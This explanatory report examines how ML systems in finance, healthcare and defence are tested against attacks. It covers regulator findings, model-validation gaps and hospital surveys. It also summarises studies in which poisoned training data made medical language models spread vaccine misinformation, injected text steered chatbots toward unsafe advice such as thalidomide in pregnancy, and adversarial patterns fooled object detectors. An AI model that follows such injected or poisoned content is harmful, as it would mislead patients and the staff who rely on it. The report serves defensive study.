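A review before deployment may not cover the model's security. Legal 500 describes the more common controls as "data-risk controls", and a firm could check where customer data goes without asking whether anyone can fool the model. The review also goes out of date when the supplier changes its product. Members of the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA convene, noted in February 2026 that suppliers often make changes at short notice and that firms may have little control over the changes.

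AI agents make the shortage of later checks more serious. Among the firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, though only 2% (about two firms) reported agents with broad autonomy. Most agents support decisions that people make and carry out. This limits the damage from a wrong payment, but these agents may still read confidential records and untrusted documents. In a Hong Kong survey of 20 large financial institutions and their 78 local affiliates, 90% of institutions had connected AI tools to internal systems, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*.

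### What supervisors found inside firms

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025, it examined AI at some of the largest, and in April 2026 it described the common weaknesses in a letter to the whole industry. APRA (2026) reports that security testing did not fully cover AI systems or attacks that use AI. It also found that identity and access management had not yet adapted to AI agents.

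A good internal audit could catch a missing test, but many audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI. They found agents, automated decisions and software written with AI especially hard to assess. They often relied on one-time checks of a sample, and few firms continuously monitored their models for problems. As a result, checking often lagged behind deployment.

Boards were poorly placed to notice these gaps. APRA found that they were keenly interested in the benefits of AI, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to question management about the risks. They relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries. Directors who see a supplier's demonstration learn what the product does in normal use, but little about what happens when somebody attacks it.

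APRA also criticised a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology". The 2024 UK survey suggests this was common there too, as 66% of respondents used general practices for data privacy and security, while only 19% used practices specific to AI. General practices protect the model file, but they were not designed to find a payment pattern that a fraud model wrongly accepts.

APRA's findings are stronger evidence than a survey because supervisors questioned the firms and could look beyond their written policies. But APRA did not state in its letter how many firms it examined or how many had each weakness. It wrote the letter to get firms to fix problems, so the letter concentrates on failings. Smaller firms may have larger gaps because they can afford fewer specialists, or smaller gaps because they run fewer systems.

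The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, sets out observations from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and its work with firms that test AI products in its AI Lab. It includes 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA did not draw a random sample, so the examples show what happens at some firms but not how common it is.

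The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms accepted suppliers' assurances without challenging or testing them. Some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. Others deployed tools before adding governance, so staff had no clear way to escalate a risk when it emerged. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

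The FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on human review. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), human review can give a false sense of comfort while problems in the model or its governance remain. For example, if a bank employee approves 300 AI recommendations a day, an attacker could get a wrong one approved by making it look ordinary, and the bank's records would still show that a person had checked it.

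Much of the testing that the FCA praises has little to do with attackers. For example, one firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and asked a sample of customers whether the new wording was clearer. However, the FCA also recommends stress tests and steps against cyber threats.

The two regulators also differ in how firmly they press firms to act. APRA expects security assessments before deployment and throughout a system's life, and says it will pursue enforcement where appropriate if firms fail to manage AI risks adequately. The FCA's report creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms must still follow the FCA's existing rules, and they remain responsible for the AI services they buy.

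### Model risk management, step by step

Banks had routines for checking models long before they used generative AI. In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 in 2011. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied a set of principles called SS1/23 since May 2024. The two differ in detail but lead to a similar routine. For a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, it would work roughly as follows:

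1. The bank adds the model to an inventory and rates its risk, considering its complexity and how much depends on it.
2. A named person takes responsibility for the model, under a framework that the board has approved.
3. The developers record the data, method, assumptions and known limitations, and test the model.
4. Validators who did not build the model examine the reasoning behind it, repeat important tests and compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did.
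5. The bank approves the model, perhaps with conditions such as a maximum loan size.
6. Staff monitor its errors and validate it again at intervals or after a major change.

Under SR 11-7, US regulators also expect banks to validate models they buy, even if the supplier keeps some details secret. A bank that relies only on a supplier's assurances would therefore struggle to meet this guidance, which was written well before today's language models. Firms still cited SR 11-7 as the US approach in late 2025, but regulators may have revised it since, so banks should check whether the current version covers generative AI.

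Model validation can do much of the work of a security review. An inventory tells testers which models exist, and independent validators have a reason to look for faults that the developers missed. But the usual calculations leave out the attacker. Let L(f(x), y) be the loss when a model gives the output f(x) and the true outcome is y. Validation estimates the average loss,

E[L(f(x), y)],

for cases like those in the bank's records. A security reviewer wants to know

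E[max L(f(x + d), y)],

where the maximum is over every change d that the person behind the case could make. Making no change is always an option, so the second average can't be lower than the first. It can be far higher, and data on past customers will not reveal the difference unless some of them were already making the most damaging changes.

Validators often use sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input and measure how much the output changes. Changing one input at a time can miss an attack. In the earlier example of a linear fraud model with 100 features, lowering any single feature by 0.1 reduces the fraud probability only from 0.622 to 0.620. The model would look stable, even though lowering all 100 features by the same amount gets the payment through. Validators can also search for harmful combinations of changes, but someone has to decide to include that search.

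Monitoring can also detect an attack too late. Suppose a gang finds a combination of answers that the loan model accepts, takes out loans in January and makes the repayments until June. For five months, the bank's records show these borrowers as good customers. If the bank retrains the model on those records during that time, the model will learn that such applicants repay.

Generative AI makes routine validation harder still. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread, because it was no longer feasible to understand how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. Some suggested paying more attention to testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. This would suit a security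 review well, because the damage an injected instruction can do depends mainly on which tools and records are connected to the model.

The June minutes in the AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop proposal to test both the whole system and its separate parts, because a supplier can update one part independently. The workshop's case study included adversarial testing. Members also said that firms often class generative AI systems as high risk under SS1/23, which makes it harder to match the controls to the actual risk. If a bank gives the same rating to a tool that drafts meeting notes and an agent that reads loan applications, its validators may spend scarce time on the less risky one.

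### Experiments on fraud, credit and identity models

Experiments can show which weaknesses validation would miss. The attacks by Zeng and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that a model is much easier to fool if it relies on fields that customers control. A model's inputs can therefore protect it, even if nobody chose them for security reasons.

A bank could check for this using feature importance, a method that ranks inputs by how much they contribute to a model's predictions. In the 2024 UK survey, 72% of firms used it. A reviewer could mark every input in the ranking that a customer can influence. If the top five inputs to a loan model include stated income, stated rent and the purpose of the loan, the model needs further review. This check takes an afternoon and requires no attack software, but it can't show how the inputs act in combination.

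The type of model also affects how realistic an experiment is. Gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, was the most common type in the 2024 survey, at 32% of use cases. A tree's output changes in jumps, so an attacker can't follow its gradient as with a neural network. They would need to query the model many times or develop the attack on a substitute model. A success rate measured on a neural network may therefore not apply to a bank's model.

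Credit applicants can sometimes test a model more easily than card fraudsters can. Some lenders give an indicative decision before a full application, so an applicant could try several incomes and see which ones pass. However, a lender may ask for payslips before paying out, and the experiment by Zeng and colleagues did not include such checks. A realistic test would follow the false application until the loan was paid out and count how many attempts the lender allowed.

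A bank whose fraud model learns from new payments could repeat the poisoning tests of Paladini and colleagues on a copy of its own system. The test should include the bank's blocking rules and investigators, and use no more planted payments than a gang could afford.

For identity checks, an attacker may not need to alter an image at all. Many banks let new customers open an account by photographing their passport and their face, and a model decides whether the two match. Validators can measure how often it wrongly matches two random people. Suppose that this happens once in 10,000 comparisons. A criminal with 5,000 stolen passports could use their own software to find the photograph most like their face. If that software agreed with the bank's model and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one passport would match is

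1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The validators' figure would still be correct, because it applies to strangers who pick a passport at random. The bank's risk also depends on its other checks, such as whether the passport has been reported stolen and whether the camera is filming a live person.

A tester should also find out whether an applicant can replace the camera's picture with a prepared file. In the *STROKE* experiment, altered images fooled a classifier far more often as files than as photographs. The study did not test identity checks, but if the same holds for them, protecting the bank's app may help as much as improving the face model.

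### The case that banks are already well prepared

Banks can fairly argue that they have more experience with adaptive opponents than most users of ML. When a fraudster finds a gap, the bank loses money and customers complain, so it has a reason to close the gap. It can retrain the model, add a rule or send more payments to investigators. In the 2024 survey, 33% of firms used AI to detect fraud, and respondents rated fraud and money laundering controls among the areas where AI helped most. For card payments, banks may well have learned more from years of attacks by real criminals than they would from a week of red-teaming.

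This experience is less useful for attacks that cause no visible loss. An outsider who copies a model or works out whose records trained it may take no money, so no customer complains. The experience also applies mainly to payments. In the 2026 survey, generative AI made up 56% of the systems, and operations and IT had the largest share of deployments, about 31%. A bank's fraud team may never see an assistant that searches staff records or writes software.

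Close supervision also counts in the banks' favour. APRA and the FCA could question firms about their use of AI and publish what they found, and UK firms told the Bank that their own risk teams' caution had delayed some deployments. Firms' caution about agents also seems real. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments.

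But supervisors have found gaps in security testing at some of the firms they watch most closely. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the UK government, the Bank of England and the FCA were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI in finance (Deschamps Marquis, 2026, *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence*). The FCA's examples of good and poor practice came out of its response to that inquiry. According to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its Financial Policy Committee expects the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

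The argument for banks is therefore strongest for fraud models that they built themselves and that criminals attack every day, and much weaker for a purchased language model with access to customer records. The bank has less experience of how people attack such a system, probably understands it less well, and may have only the supplier's assurance that anyone has tested it.

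## What has been examined in healthcare, and what has not?

ML systems reach patients by three main routes: medical devices that a regulator authorises, prediction models supplied inside electronic health records, and general tools such as note-taking assistants and chatbots. In the US, makers of connected devices must show the regulator how they deal with cyberattacks before they can sell them. On the other two routes, hospitals and suppliers largely decide for themselves how to check a model, and the main national survey of hospitals covers accuracy and bias but not attacks. US privacy rules require hospitals to assess the risks to electronic patient data, but a hospital can do so without testing whether anyone can fool its models.

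All three routes are widely used. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2025 survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 55% of non-federal US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, 70% to predict how inpatients' health would develop, and 73% to draft notes from recordings of consultations.

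### Regulated medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The 4 September 2026 update has 1,614 entries, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives 1,451 for the year before and reports that none of the listed devices uses generative AI. The total leaves out newly authorised devices whose decision summaries the FDA has not yet published, which are added in a later update, according to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Because the total counts authorisations, it doesn't show how many hospitals use each device.

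Congress added section 524B to the device law in December 2022. The section covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features an attacker could exploit. Since 29 March 2023, a company that applies to sell such a device has had to give the FDA:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, with updates when needed
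- a list of the device's software components

None of these duties mentions ML. In its cybersecurity guidance, which it updated in June 2025 to cover section 524B, the FDA also recommends that companies work out who might attack the device and how, and submit penetration test results. But if the device is software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, testers might break into the server and examine every software library without altering an X-ray to see whether the model misses the collapse.

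The FDA addressed that gap in separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued for comment in January 2025. The draft lists poisoning, evasion, and attempts to copy a model or infer details of its training data among the threats to such devices, and the FDA asks companies to explain how they deal with them. But even final FDA guidance contains only recommendations, and a company may satisfy the law in another way.

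Many devices also predate the law. The FDA's list had 692 entries in October 2023, about 43% of the current total, and the companies behind nearly all of them must have applied before section 524B took effect. The FDA had been asking about cybersecurity since 2014, so these devices may have had some review, but under weaker rules.

Some decision-support software falls outside device law. Under a 2016 statute, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works with ordinary medical information such as the patient's record, it offers recommendations to a professional, and it lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that suggests a drug and shows its reasons could meet these conditions, but the X-ray program fails the first because it analyses images. Scheduling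 and billing software also falls outside device law.

The fourth condition gives some protection against an attack, because a doctor who sees an absurd reason can reject the advice. It helps much less if the attacker has changed the patient's record. For example, a false kidney test result would produce a sensible-looking reason for the wrong dose.

### Prediction models inside health records

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, reports that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. About half used models from other companies, and half had built some of their own. Richwine and colleagues found that one records supplier, Epic, served 53% of hospitals in 2025. A weakness in a widely used Epic model could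 therefore affect many hospitals at once, but good testing by Epic would protect all of them.

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, Health Affairs, 2025) is the best-known study of how hospitals check these models. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

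Nong and colleagues used the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. Chang and colleagues used the same survey and its 2024 edition, but reported separately on hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models. The table gives their results for hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Check, using the hospital's own data | 2023: all or most models | 2023: any models | 2024: all or most models | 2024: any models |
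|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after deployment | not asked | not asked | 58% | 79% |
| Resistance to attack | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked |

A 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after deployment. That figure matches the share that monitored all or most of their models. The share rises to 79% when hospitals that monitored only some are included.

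In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. If Chang and colleagues left those answers in the total, as their notes suggest, only about 3% to 5% reported evaluating no models. The survey goes to the chief executive, with a request that the person who knows most about the hospital's technology answer it. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked a model for accuracy, a figure for security tests from the same source would also be unreliable.

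Later editions of the survey also have no questions on testing AI against attacks. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has questions on the accuracy and bias of predictive and generative AI, and on later monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact". The questionnaire from the American Hospital Association (2026) keeps these and adds AI agents to its questions on use. Other questions do cover security. Hospitals without electronic records can give security concerns as a reason, and in 2025 hospitals could report that cybersecurity risks stopped them from exchanging records.

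The question about who is accountable for evaluating AI has the same gap. Respondents can choose a senior executive, an AI committee, a decision-support committee, department leaders or IT staff, but the security team is not a separate option. In 2024, 41% chose IT staff, the lowest share for any named group. Some security specialists may be among the IT staff or sit on the committees.

Hospitals and their suppliers may test the security of their systems even though the survey did not ask about it. Adding a row for security testing to the survey's table of evaluations would produce an estimate of how common it is. The survey would be a much better way to ask than a poll of people who attend security conferences, because its 2024 response rate was 51% and the researchers weighted the answers to make them more representative.

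The hospitals least able to test a model are also the most likely to rely on someone else's tests. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", while many richer ones design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house. Buying has one advantage for attack testing, because a large supplier can afford specialists whom a rural hospital could not hire, but the hospital needs to see the supplier's results.

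US rules currently require suppliers of certified record systems to provide model cards for their decision-support models. *The VIBE-HI framework* (2026) reports that the government proposed in December 2025 to drop this requirement. Without a model card, a hospital may not even know what data trained the model, although a card would not usually prove that anyone had attacked the model.

Money is a more plausible motive for attacking a healthcare model than hurting a patient, since there are simpler ways to hurt someone than manipulating a risk score. Richwine and colleagues found that 45% of hospitals used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from patients' notes. A clinic could learn which phrases lead to a better-paid code and add them to its records. An accuracy check on last year's notes would probably miss this, for the same reason that validation misses a fraudster who adapts to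 a bank's model.

### Note-taking assistants and chatbots

Hospitals have adopted generative AI much faster than they planned. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into their record systems in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, almost double. Richwine and colleagues put hospitals' use of generative AI at 77% in 2025, but that figure is not limited to built-in tools, so it can't be compared directly with the 2024 figure.

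Some of this growth came in hospitals with little practice at checking models. Everson and colleagues counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. About a third of hospitals that used such models applied none, and 28% of that group already had generative AI in their records, compared with 40% of hospitals that applied all three.

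The most detailed audit of these tools comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system for veterans. Its hospitals are federal, so the surveys above leave them out. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff may use both chatbots with patient information.

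The inspectors found that staff used the chatbots for clinical work without the safeguards the department applied to a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts notes. The department classed that tool as "high-impact", and White House budget office rules require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight for tools in that class. It did not class the chatbots that way, and its AI leaders compared them to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text, including entries for medical records. Of 135 prompts staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

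The inspectors were reviewing patient safety and did not test whether anyone could attack the chatbots, but several of their findings matter for security. Local staff could develop or buy AI without formal approval, so central teams might not know which tools to test. The department also had no way to identify which records a chatbot had helped to write. If an attacker made a chatbot leave allergies out of its summaries for a week, investigators could not easily find the affected patients.

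The department's staff file about 180,000 safety reports a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI. This is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because the reporting form had no category for AI. The official responsible for AI at the department's patient safety centre also said that staff might record what happened to a patient without identifying the tool's role.

Neither chatbot could search the web during the inspection, but the department has since turned on web search for Copilot Chat, and that change deserves its own security review. A chatbot that reads both patient information and outside web pages has two of the three ingredients for the kind of leak described earlier, and its outgoing search queries might supply the third. How much a malicious page could obtain depends on Microsoft's protections and the department's settings.

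The department accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third, with a target date of April 2027. The promised measures include performance checks before deployment, monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. The department did not list resistance to prompt injection, though its planned technical controls could cover it.

In June 2025, NHS England warned hospitals, general practices and suppliers that healthcare staff were widely using note-taking tools that did not meet its standards. The warning included no count of tools tested. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk systems to withstand attacks such as poisoning and evasion, where appropriate, but these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

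Individual hospitals can do better than the national pattern. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital that involved its cybersecurity team, lawyers and doctors early in governing a language model. Doctors saw the tool in a test environment during a one-hour session before launch. Such a session can reveal an awkward interface or a poor summary, but an attacker would have far longer to look for weaknesses.

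AI tools that can act as well as write will need closer examination. According to *The VIBE-HI framework*, Oracle Health gave its clinical agent the ability to create orders autonomously in February 2026, and in March Epic announced a platform that lets any member of a health system's staff configure an agent. The same paper cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies for keeping an inventory of AI and its origins. Agents that staff configure themselves may therefore never be recorded.

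### Three experiments on medical AI

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) planted false medical claims in a public dataset that developers use to train language models. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, and clinicians judged the output without knowing which model had produced it. In one test, the researchers replaced 0.001% of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 generated articles, cost $5 and raised harmful output by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on benchmark scores would not have detected the poisoning.

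The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's statements against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of warnings that are correct, was 85.7%, so about one warning in five would have been false.

Unlike a hospital's chatbot, these models were small, had no post-training as assistants, and received the false articles without a developer's filters. The experiment is a good reason to test a medical model on specific dangerous claims, but it can't show how often a commercial model would repeat them to a doctor.

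*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee et al., 2025) tested prompt injection in simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. The study used 12 clinical scenarios and three inexpensive commercial models, with 108 conversations containing injected text and 108 without. The injected text pushed the models towards unsafe advice, such as recommending that a pregnant woman take thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. It succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations (94.4%), and the unsafe advice persisted in later replies in 75 of them.

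More advanced models did little better. The attack worked five times out of five against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times out of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. But five attempts is very few, and an attack that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five attempts in about one test out of 20.

The attacker in this experiment could add text to the conversation, as a malicious browser extension might. An attacker with that access could often show the patient false advice directly, without the chatbot. The study did not test the more worrying case for a hospital, in which a doctor's AI assistant reads text hidden in a referral letter or web page. The simulated patients also never asked a pharmacist or questioned the advice.

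The study of altered images comes closest to clinical conditions. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues trained a program to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and missed it in 94% of those with tumours removed. After the researchers told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. A cancer-screening model misclassified every altered scan.

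With a hospital's permission, the researchers also connected a small device to its network and intercepted scans on their way from the scanner, so scans could be intercepted this way in at least one hospital in 2019. The radiologists' test was less realistic, because they reviewed an artificial set in which most scans had been altered. In practice, a doctor would also often compare a scan with older ones or order a biopsy.

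Since the altered scans fooled experienced people too, a more robust model would not have solved the problem. The hospital needed to protect the scans, for instance by encrypting them in transit and having the scanner sign each one digitally. The evasion attacks described earlier are different, because a person would still read the altered image correctly. A reviewer should test for both kinds of attack, because the scanner's signature doesn't help if the attacker can influence what the scanner captures or the signing software.

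### The case for dealing with ransomware first

Hospital security staff can reasonably object that they have more urgent problems than the security of machine learning systems. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments across the US. They got in through a remote-access service that lacked multi-factor authentication, a basic control that requires more than a password. The attack exposed data on about 190 million people. In an American Hospital Association survey of almost 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care.

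Four months later, ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. One of them, King's College Hospital, later confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test was a contributing factor.

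Old equipment adds to the danger. In 2022, the FBI cited a security firm's finding that 53% of connected medical devices and similar equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. The firm had a commercial interest in a high figure, and attackers can't always reach a known vulnerability. Even so, an attacker doesn't need to understand neural networks to exploit a scanner whose operating system no longer receives updates.

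On this evidence, a hospital that lacks both multi-factor authentication and reliable backups should put those in place before it pays for adversarial testing. The harm from ransomware is large and documented, while the three experiments show only what an attacker could do under favourable conditions. The comparison is uneven, though, because ransomware attackers reveal the attack when they demand money, whereas a manipulated summary would look like one more error in a busy ward. The VA's records show how easily a hospital could fail to connect that error with the tool.

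The two problems also share many remedies. Separating scanners from the rest of the network makes it harder to spread ransomware and to alter images. A list of software components helps staff deal with both outdated libraries and compromised model files. Limiting an assistant to the current patient's record reduces the data an attacker can reach through it with either a stolen password or an injected instruction. These measures cost much less than a full red-team exercise, and a hospital can extend them to its ML systems without taking staff off ransomware work.

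## What has been examined in defence, and what has not?

The US military tests the networks and software around its ML systems, but its methods for attacking the models themselves are at an early stage. The best-documented public case is an Army command system, where the reported faults were in access control, logging and ordinary software rather than in a model. Secrecy makes it impossible to tell how typical that case is.

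Armed forces have good reason to keep test results secret, since a list of a drone's weaknesses would help an enemy attack it. In the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic trials of weapons. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that testers assessed how well upgraded control software for the Tomahawk missile withstands cyberattack, but the result is in a classified report.

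Other public evidence comes from auditors, parliaments and leaks. In a 2020 audit of military AI projects, the Pentagon's inspector general found that units and contractors did not consistently enforce strong passwords or watch their networks for unusual activity. A 2025 report on AI by the UK House of Commons Defence Committee dealt mainly with skills, infrastructure and industry. The most detailed evidence is American, and it probably gives a distorted picture, because leaks tend to reveal failures and press releases tend to describe successes.

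### Office assistants

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, offers commercial language models for everyday office work. It gave three million personnel access to Google's Gemini, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform*. The Air Force's Personnel Center lists Grok and ChatGPT as later additions.

How much harm prompt injection could do here depends on what the assistant can access. An opinion article in DefenseScoop criticised GenAI.mil for having no programming interface, which meant nobody could connect it to mission planning software or logistics trackers. This was inconvenient for users, but it also prevented a manipulated model from changing a flight plan, although the model could still mislead its reader.

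CamoGPT, an older military chatbot, cannot access the web, which protects it from malicious pages, but it can process information classified as Secret, so a leak could do more harm. According to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, a defence official said that CamoGPT and another older tool, Ask Sage, had "more security and applications" than GenAI.mil, but this is one person's opinion, not a test result.

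At least one military chatbot, the Department of the Air Force's NIPRGPT, has had an adversarial test. The department's *NIPRGPT FAQ* states that a certified red team extensively tested the chatbot's infrastructure and language models. Without the results, an outsider can't tell which attacks the team tried or how many succeeded.

The Pentagon has also used "red-teaming" in its looser sense. Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for summarising notes and giving medical advice. They found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The total combines security weaknesses with other faults, so it doesn't show how many of the 800 an attacker could exploit.

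### The Army's command prototype

Command and intelligence software combines information from many sources to help officers decide where to send troops or fire weapons. The Army uses one such system, the Maven Smart System, to analyse satellite images, drone footage and other sensor data. Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the Army. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that this arrangement gives the military less reason to develop the expertise to understand the system's risks.

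The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Defense Post reports that the defence company Anduril received a contract worth nearly $100 million to develop it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Army leaders want AI in the system to help people make decisions "at machine speed", according to the Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

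On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. Chiulli found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. According to The Sunday Guardian, Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access.

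The table lists the main faults, as summarised by Reuters reporter Stone and in Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*. The last column is an inference about how each fault could affect an ML component.

| Fault in the memo | Type of fault | Possible effect on an ML component |
|---|---|---|
| Any authorised user could see all the data | Access control | One stolen account could expose everything a model reads |
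| The Army could not see what users were doing | Logging | Investigators could not trace a bad recommendation to altered data |
| Several third-party applications had serious vulnerabilities, and the Army could not verify that the software was secure | Ordinary software security | An intruder might be able to replace a model or change its inputs |

None of these faults is specific to ML, and an attacker could exploit them without knowing how a model works. Fixing all three would not show whether anyone had tried to deceive the models.

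The Army said it had mitigated the risks. Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work, according to Particle.news, which summarises other outlets' reporting. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This could be true if the faults were in other companies' applications, but Chiulli's warning covered both "the platform" and the third-party applications it hosted. All these replies came from organisations with a stake in the programme, so a published retest would be better evidence.

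The memo also shows that the review worked as intended. According to The Defense Post, the memo was part of a wider effort to find and fix vulnerabilities, and Chiulli identified them while the system was still a prototype. But soldiers were already using the prototype. In an article of 30 September, Anduril described a live-fire exercise in which they fired 26 artillery missions with NGC2. The Army has since expanded the prototype rapidly and tested it again in July 2026, and its leaders now consider it "ready to scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

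### Perception in drones and weapons

An enemy partly controls what a drone's camera films. It might want the drone's object detector, the model that finds vehicles or people in an image, to miss a real tank or mistake a decoy for one. Armies have long used camouflage nets and dummy tanks, which can fool people as well as machines. A printed pattern that fools only the model is most dangerous when no analyst checks the picture.

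A pattern meant to fool an object detector has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Song, Eykholt and colleagues tested this with stop signs in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). In a laboratory, a widely used detector failed to recognise the altered signs in over 85% of video frames. Outdoors, it failed in 72.5% of frames when a printed poster covered the sign and in 63.5% when the researchers used stickers.

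An attack's success rate per frame does not show whether a drone would miss its target. Suppose a detector misses a tank in 72.5% of frames and each frame is independent. The probability that it misses the tank in all of ten frames is 0.725¹⁰, or about 4%. But if the drone's software avoids false alarms by ignoring anything the detector finds in fewer than five of the ten frames, it will overlook the tank about 89% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so they are not independent, but the example shows why testers need to attack the whole system and not just the detector.

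In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues tested a similar attack on a detector that finds cars in overhead images. They placed printed patterns on or near cars, which made the detector much worse at finding the cars. They also examined how lighting, weather and distance affected the attack. Their experiment is closer to military surveillance than the stop-sign tests were, but the targets were ordinary cars and the detector was not part of a weapon.

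DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded two programmes on such attacks. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which ran until 2024, aimed to develop defences that work against many kinds of attack. Its public results include Armory, software for testing attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places. These tools make it easier to compare defences, but they do not show how a particular drone would perform in combat.

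Its successor, SABER, aims to build a red team that can attack complete military systems. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers usually test attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. The agency says nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to military AI "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to find vulnerabilities in AI systems already on the battlefield.

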